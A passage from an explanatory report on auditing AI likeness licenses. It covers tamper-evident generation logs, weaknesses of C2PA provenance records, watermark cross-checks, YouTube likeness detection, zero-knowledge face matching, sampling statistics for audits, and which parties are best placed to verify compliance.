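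An audit also needs to cover a long enough period. In the same negotiations, the union was willing to accept an annual request for information about payments for performances reused in another game. It opposed limiting the information to the previous 12 months because games take much longer than that to make. An audit clause in the skincare license should cover the whole term and about a year afterwards, since advertisements sometimes keep running after they should have stopped.

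### Signed generation logs

A useful log would have one entry per video, listing the license number, the version of the consent record, the account that made the request, the time and the decision. It would also include a hash of the finished file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file in any way. A fingerprint would not work for this because it is designed to stay the same after small changes.

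The log can protect itself against later editing if each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

*h*(*n*) = hash of [*h*(*n* − 1) and entry *n*].

If an employee deletes entry 212, the code in entry 213 no longer matches the entry before it. The deployer could still recalculate every later code and sign the altered log, so it should send the latest code to an outsider each day. The consent registry could hold these codes without seeing any scripts. Once the registry has a code, the deployer can't change any earlier entry without creating a mismatch.

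None of this exposes a video that was never logged. The generator can make it harder to leave a video out by withholding each file until the log returns a receipt. An auditor can also compare the log with other companies' records, such as the video tool's invoices, the advertising platform's accounts and the registry's count of queries. If the log lists 400 videos and the tool's invoices cover 530, the company has to explain the other 130. They may be rejected drafts, but those belong in the log too because they use the actor's likeness.

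Ren proposes, but did not test, a related control called settlement, in which the usage record, the price and the payout should match. It would work best when the company pays the actor per video, because the company would then have to hide a use from its accounts as well as from the log.

A log can be complete, with every hash and signature valid, and still contain false information, such as a sun cream labelled "moisturiser". The auditor therefore has to watch some of the videos.

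### C2PA records as evidence

If the actor finds an unfamiliar video online, somebody has to work out where it came from before checking it against the log. The C2PA provenance record is an obvious place to start, because it is supposed to identify the tool that made the video and the date it was made. However, C2PA is less secure than its wide adoption suggests.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the standard and several of the tools that check it. They concluded that it achieves neither of its own two security goals, which are to detect tampering with the record and with the protected parts of the file. Three of their findings matter for licenses:

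- Someone can replace a record's timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. A company that made a video in March 2027, after the license expired, could attach a February date.
- Checking tools don't have to look up whether a signing certificate (the digital ID behind a signature) has been revoked. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after a photographer had used the camera to sign an AI image. Months later, one tool still rated that image's signature valid and another rated it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
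- Records can expire. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Performers often discover misuse late, so the evidence could lapse before a hearing.

The official certification programme doesn't solve these problems, because it relies largely on what companies report about themselves and doesn't inspect their code. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against using C2PA for legal evidence yet. They say version 2.3 of the standard includes some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. For the skincare license, the auditor should take the date from a log whose codes an outsider holds, and treat the date in the file only as a clue.

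The file will often have lost its record, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the record as evidence when present and "silent when absent". A missing record therefore shouldn't count for or against the company. The paper recommends using C2PA alongside watermarks, logs and contractual promises.

### Watermarks that contradict the record

A watermark lasts longer because the generator hides it in the picture itself. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that a watermark can also expose a misleading provenance record.

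A research team generated 500 images with an AI model and added an invisible 256-bit watermark to each, identifying it as AI-generated. They then signed the images with C2PA records that described a human edit and left out the AI-origin field, which the standard allows. All 500 images passed the signature check with the watermark still in place. When the team submitted one to a public checking website, the site displayed it as human-edited and warned only about the team's unfamiliar certificate.

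To fix this, they read both signals and flag any contradiction. This check correctly classified all 3,500 test files, including versions that were compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. It required 75% of the watermark's bits to match, whereas a random guess would match about half. Even the worst of the altered images matched about 90%.

That is a strong result for ordinary editing, but the team controlled both the signing and the detection, used one particularly robust watermark and tested only still images. They didn't test deliberate removal, which a dishonest licensee would have a motive to attempt, and they cite research showing that generative AI can strip many invisible watermarks.

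For a likeness license, the watermark should identify the individual video as well as show that it was made with AI. A 256-bit code has plenty of room for a license number and a log entry number. If the actor found a video marked as entry 212, the auditor could look up who requested it and what the software decided. If entry 212 didn't exist, the log would be incomplete. An unmarked video might have come from another generator, or someone might have removed the mark.

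The actor may need the deployer's help to read the mark. Anyone can verify a C2PA record, but a watermark that is both hard to remove and open to public checking is difficult to build. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) explains why. For example, people with unlimited access to the detector can keep adjusting a file until the mark disappears. But if only the deployer has the detector, the actor depends on the company under investigation. Giving the union or the registry a copy of the detector would be a reasonable compromise.

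### Likeness matching on YouTube

Logs and watermarks are little help until someone finds a suspicious video. YouTube now searches for such videos by scanning new uploads for the faces of enrolled people, who can review the matches, request removal or block them (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). In September 2026, it added voice matching to improve accuracy (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). In December, it announced that it could detect AI-simulated singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, the company's account). Days later, it opened enrollment to anyone with a YouTube account (Bell, 2026, *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection*).

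Searching online for the actor's likeness gives the most direct evidence available of whether anyone made videos outside the company's system, because it can find even a video made on a stranger's laptop. The actor could compare each match with the company's log. A moisturiser video that appears in the log is probably one of the licensed advertisements, and one that doesn't is worth investigating.

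A match only shows who appears in a video, though, so the actor would still have to judge whether the license covers it. An actor who blocked every match could take down the campaign they had been paid for. According to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, uploaders can dispute a claim in four categories, and a blocked video doesn't count as a strike against their account. It would be simpler for the license to require the company to give the actor a list of its YouTube uploads in advance.

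Finding no matches is much weaker evidence. The service checks only new uploads to one platform, while the skincare company might advertise on dozens of websites. The service will also miss some faces, especially those shown briefly or in heavy makeup.

### Proofs that keep the face or the script secret

Matching normally requires someone to hold a template of the performer's face, a list of numbers that recognition software computes from photographs. With a zero-knowledge proof, the holder can use the template without showing it to everyone who needs the result. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a person can prove that they are over 18 without disclosing their birthday.

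Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, built a version for likeness registries. It works as follows:

1. The actor registers a hidden template, *q*.
2. An advertiser runs the same recognition software on an image and gets another list of numbers, *v*.
3. The registry's software proves that the distance between *q* and *v* is at most a threshold *R*, without revealing *q*.
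4. If the proof is valid, the advertiser looks up the actor's terms.

In symbols, the proof shows that ‖*q* − *v*‖ ≤ *R*. With templates of 512 numbers, producing a proof on a laptop took about 6.7 seconds and checking one took about a third of a second. That is fast enough for an advertisement but probably too slow to scan every upload to a large platform.

The proof guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but the recognition software can still be wrong. Awan and Collomosse tested five recognition models on 6,000 pairs of faces. They set each model's threshold so that it rejected pairs showing the same person at the same rate as it accepted pairs showing different people. That error rate ranged from 1.2% to 10.2% across the models. At 1.2%, checking 10,000 pictures of other people would produce about 120 false matches with the actor. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false matches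 but miss more pictures of the actor.

Keeping the template secret is also less valuable for famous people, because anyone can compute a similar one from a published photograph. It would better protect a private person who has few pictures online.

Companies would like to prove that they kept to the license without revealing unreleased scripts. In principle, a company could lock its log with a code and prove that every entry has a permitted product and a date before the license ends. Awan and Collomosse's prototype can't do this yet because it doesn't handle time limits, membership of a list or combinations of terms. Even a perfect proof wouldn't check whether the entries are true, so a mislabelled product would still pass. For now, a human auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement is a better way to protect the scripts.

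### How many videos to check

The auditor doesn't have to watch everything. Suppose 1% of a very large collection of videos break the terms. Each randomly chosen video then has a 99% chance of being acceptable, so the chance that 300 of them are all acceptable is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor will therefore find at least one violation with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Rarer violations need much larger samples:

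| Share of videos that break the terms | Chance that 300 samples include at least one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor overlooks one in five, the chance of finding at least one at the 1% rate falls from 95% to about 91%. The auditor must also choose the videos at random, after the company has handed over the log, because a sample that the company picks is very weak evidence of compliance.

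The skincare campaign is small enough that the auditor could watch all 400 videos, which at 30 seconds each would take less than three and a half hours. If the auditor instead watched a random sample of 300, and four of the 400 videos broke the terms, the sample would have a 99.6% chance of including at least one of those four.

When a sample contains no violations, the same formula gives an upper limit on how common they could be. With 95% confidence, the violation rate *p* is no higher than the value that satisfies

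(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly *p* = 3/*n*.

If a sample of 300 videos contains no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. For a sample of 540 it is about 0.56%, which would still allow up to 56 violations in a collection of 10,000 videos.

The auditor should also check the riskiest material, such as videos from the license's last week or for newly added products. This is a good way to find violations, but those videos shouldn't count towards the estimated overall violation rate because they weren't chosen at random.

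### Why 540 clean runs don't give that limit

Ren's pilot recorded no false allows in 540 runs without valid authorization, which seems to put an upper limit of 0.56% on the failure rate. A deployer might be tempted to advertise that figure.

The calculation requires independent trials drawn at random from the requests the deployer will face. Ren's runs didn't meet this requirement, because every request concerned the same person and Ren sent each prompt three times. A system that correctly refuses a prompt once will very likely refuse it again, so repeating the prompt adds little information beyond whether the system answers consistently.

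Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If *n* runs come in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between runs in the same group, then

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If the three repeats were independent (*r* = 0), Ren would have 540 trials. If they always agreed (*r* = 1), there would be 180, and the limit would rise to about 1.7%.

That adjustment deals only with the repeats. The pilot tested only one person, and one clean result out of one gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate, which is useless and wouldn't improve with more runs of Ren's face.

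Ren avoids this mistake by calling the runs repeated trials rather than independent subjects and reporting the results as descriptive. That caution was justified, because the pilot's provenance tests produced false allows, and a deployer relying on the 540 clean runs would have had no warning of them.

To support a figure such as 0.56%, a tester would need to run about 540 requests once each, sampled from real traffic and covering different people, products and wordings. The result would apply only to that version of the system and that mix of requests, so the tester would have to repeat the test after a major update.

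### What checking costs the people involved

Performers may have to give up sensitive data to protect their likeness. Matching services need their face or voice, and each additional service that stores a template increases the risk of a leak. The 2026 film agreement bars studios from using performers' fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, apart from security on set. The Association of Talent Agents' summary of that rule doesn't mention face templates or voiceprints, which likeness matching needs. A license should require any matching service to use this data only for matching and to delete it when the performer leaves.

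Companies also have secrets to protect. A competitor who saw a log of unreleased advertisements would learn what the skincare company plans to launch, and game studios often hide a project's title even from the cast. These concerns justify limiting who sees the log, but not withholding it from everyone. An auditor could read the scripts under a confidentiality agreement and give the actor only the number of videos checked, the number of violations and a copy of each offending video.

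The cost of an audit is a bigger obstacle for people with small contracts. Watching and checking 300 videos at two minutes each takes ten hours. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the audit would cost $1,000, which was Adam Coy's entire fee.

Licensors can share much of the cost of verification. One test of whether a generator correctly applies end dates and product lists can serve every actor on the platform. An auditor could then pick a random 5% of licenses each year for a full check. Because no licensee would know in advance whether it would be picked, all of them would have a reason to comply with the terms. The deployer could fund this with a small charge on every license, and a licensee that broke its terms should pay for its own audit. YouTube's matching service, which is free to join, also lets small licensors search for unauthorized videos, something only celebrities could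 once afford to do.

### Who should do the checking

No single party can see all the evidence, and most parties have some reason to look harder at one kind of error than another.

| Verifier | What they can check best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Performer | Published videos, especially their tone | Can't see the logs or unpublished work |
| Union | Usage reports, with arbitration if they look wrong | Has power only over companies bound by its agreements |
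| Registry | Whether its count of queries matches the company's log | Knows nothing about generators that never ask |
| Independent auditor | Logs, scripts and the system itself | May depend on the company for future work |
| Regulator | Companies that never signed anything | Has limited staff and many other duties |

An independent auditor is best placed to check that the system applies the license and that the log is complete, because both checks require confidential records and some technical skill. But the auditor shouldn't depend on the deployer for the job. A union or registry could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them at random, and deployers could pay for the audits through a common fund.

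The union is better placed than the performer to follow up, because a performer who accuses a studio risks losing work. The union can also pursue the same complaint for many members and notice that one employer's reports are always suspiciously low. Someone without a union, such as Coy, would need a license that provides for an audit and cheap arbitration.

A regulator matters most for people and companies outside the contracts. It may be able to demand records from a company that runs a generator without checking any registry, which neither a union nor a private auditor can do. But regulators often act only after somebody else has found the problem, as happened with Meta's celebrity voices.

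The actor in the skincare license should still watch some of the videos. An auditor can confirm that a video shows a permitted product, has a valid date and matches a log entry, and can apply the tone rubric to the script. But the actor is more likely to notice that the replica has started to sound sarcastic. Twenty randomly chosen videos every few months would take about ten minutes to watch.
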